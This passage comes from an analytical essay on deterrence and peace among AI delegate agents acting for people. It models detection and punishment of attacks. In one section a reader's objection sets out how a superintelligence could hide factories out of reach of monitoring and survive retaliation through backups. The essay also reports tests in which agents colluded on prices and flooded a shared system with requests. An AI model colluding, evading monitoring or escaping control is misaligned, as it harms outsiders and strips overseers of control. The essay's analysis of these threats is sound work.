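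A defender can detect an intruder by noticing any one step of the attack, so attacks that need many steps are harder to hide. If each step has a 10% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, a ten-step attack has about a 65% chance of being detected. Larger attacks also tend to leave more traces.

Detection must have consequences, and it helps if someone can stop the attacker before it benefits. Suppose a completed attack would gain Ben's delegate *G*, others would stop it in time with probability *b*, and they would identify it with probability *d* and impose a loss of *L*. Attacking pays if

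(1 − b)G > dL.

With G = 40, L = 60 and a 30% chance of detection, the delegate expects to gain 40 and lose 18, so it attacks. Raising the chance of detection to 65% increases the expected loss to 39, which is still less than the gain. If there is also a 25% chance of stopping the attack in time, the expected gain falls to 30 and the delegate no longer has a reason to attack.

Peace among AI agents doesn't require a ruler. Platforms can delay dangerous commands, customers can refuse to deal with a known attacker, and a third party can hold deposits. But each must do its part, and a customer may prefer to keep buying from an attacker that offers good prices.

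Like retaliation, punishing unprovoked attacks raises the threshold for striking out of fear, although a delegate that is almost certain of being attacked should still strike first. Cankaya acknowledges that spite and old grievances can also lead some parties to attack even when attacking leaves them worse off.

The dilemma is weakest for attacks that need only one command, because there are few steps to notice. Ada's best chance is to detect preparations, such as the theft of a password. Attacks by large groups should be easier to expose, since any member can inform on the others. If each of 100 members has an independent 1% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 63%. But 100 copies of one AI model that all make the same choice would have only a 1% chance of producing an informer.

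#### Could a superintelligence escape the dilemma?

A reader commented on the essay that the argument fails for a superintelligence. Such an AI could move some of its factories underground or into space, where rivals could not monitor them, and then use those factories to build more. It would need no human helpers who might expose it. It could attack once it had invented a weapon that nobody was prepared for, and retaliation would hardly matter if its backups survived.

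This is a serious objection because hiding would defeat both detection and punishment. The danger depends on how fast the hidden AI's rivals grow. If a hidden AI starts with 1% of its rivals' resources and doubles them every month, it catches up in just under seven months if the rivals don't grow. If the rivals double theirs every two months, it needs about 13 months, and if they grow as fast as it does, it never catches up. However, a new weapon could make up for having fewer resources.

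The reader conceded that the dilemma might work before superintelligence exists, or if the powers agreed not to build it. Ada's and Ben's delegates are in the first situation. They rent their computing power from companies that keep records, so the delegates would find it much harder to build up strength unnoticed.

### Whether delegates could form a community

#### What training gives them in common

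Delegates built on the same model start with more in common than most allied states do. Even different companies' models learn from much of the same human writing, including a great deal about promises, fairness and peace. But Anthropic cautions that models inherit the content of human norms but not necessarily the disposition to follow them. In one of its tests, agents sharing a system that could run only a limited number of jobs sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

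Training could also make a delegate give some weight to its rivals' interests, which would raise its threshold for striking, as in the earlier example. But Ada might object, because she is paying for a delegate that acts for her. Goodwill among delegates can also hurt outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a pricing game, each told to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even when they could not talk, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

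#### Whether they respond to one another

Responsiveness requires a delegate to say what it knows and take in what others tell it. Anthropic tested this by dividing facts among four agents so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

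For Ada and Ben, the missing fact might be an innocent explanation for a suspicious login. Most of the models tested might have failed to mention it or given it too little weight. Mythos 5 did much better, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

#### What copying and retuning do to reputation

People can predict a neighbour partly because the neighbour has a past and expects a future. Anthropic notes that agents have no reputation to lose and that anyone running an agent can copy or repurpose it at will. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that Ada will change her delegate's model or instructions. The chance that she changes neither in a year is only 28%, so a year of good behaviour may be little help in predicting the delegate that Ben's delegate now faces.

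Ada could also delete a delegate that had attacked someone and start again under a new name. Other delegates can discourage this by making newcomers earn their trust. If a newcomer may make only small deals for its first six months, and this limit costs its principal 5 a month in lost business, a fresh start costs 30. An attack that gains less than 30 is then not worthwhile. But the rule also restricts honest newcomers, and it works only if most delegates follow it.

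Ada's own reputation still counts after she changes the model, as does a gesture she pays for herself. The predictable conduct that Deutsch required would therefore have to come mainly from her.

#### When the principals fall out

Suppose Ada's and Ben's delegates have worked together peacefully for years, and then Ada and Ben quarrel over a patent. Ada orders her delegate to lock Ben's out. If it obeys, the peace ends at once, however well the delegates understood each other. If it refuses, she can replace it that evening.

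A principal whose agent refuses to attack can replace it, so the peace could survive only if every replacement she could find also refused. Large developers might train all their models to refuse orders to attack, much as the societies in Fry and colleagues' sample taught norms against war. But a principal with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of that training, and one willing supplier is enough to equip every principal who wants to attack.

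Delegates could still prevent many quarrels from getting that far. They could settle a disputed invoice before either principal became angry, and tell Ada when Ben's apparent hostility was a software error. They could also agree, with their principals' consent, that each would wait two days before carrying out an order to disable the other. The delay would protect Ben from an order given in anger, but not from a principal who still wanted to attack after it ended.
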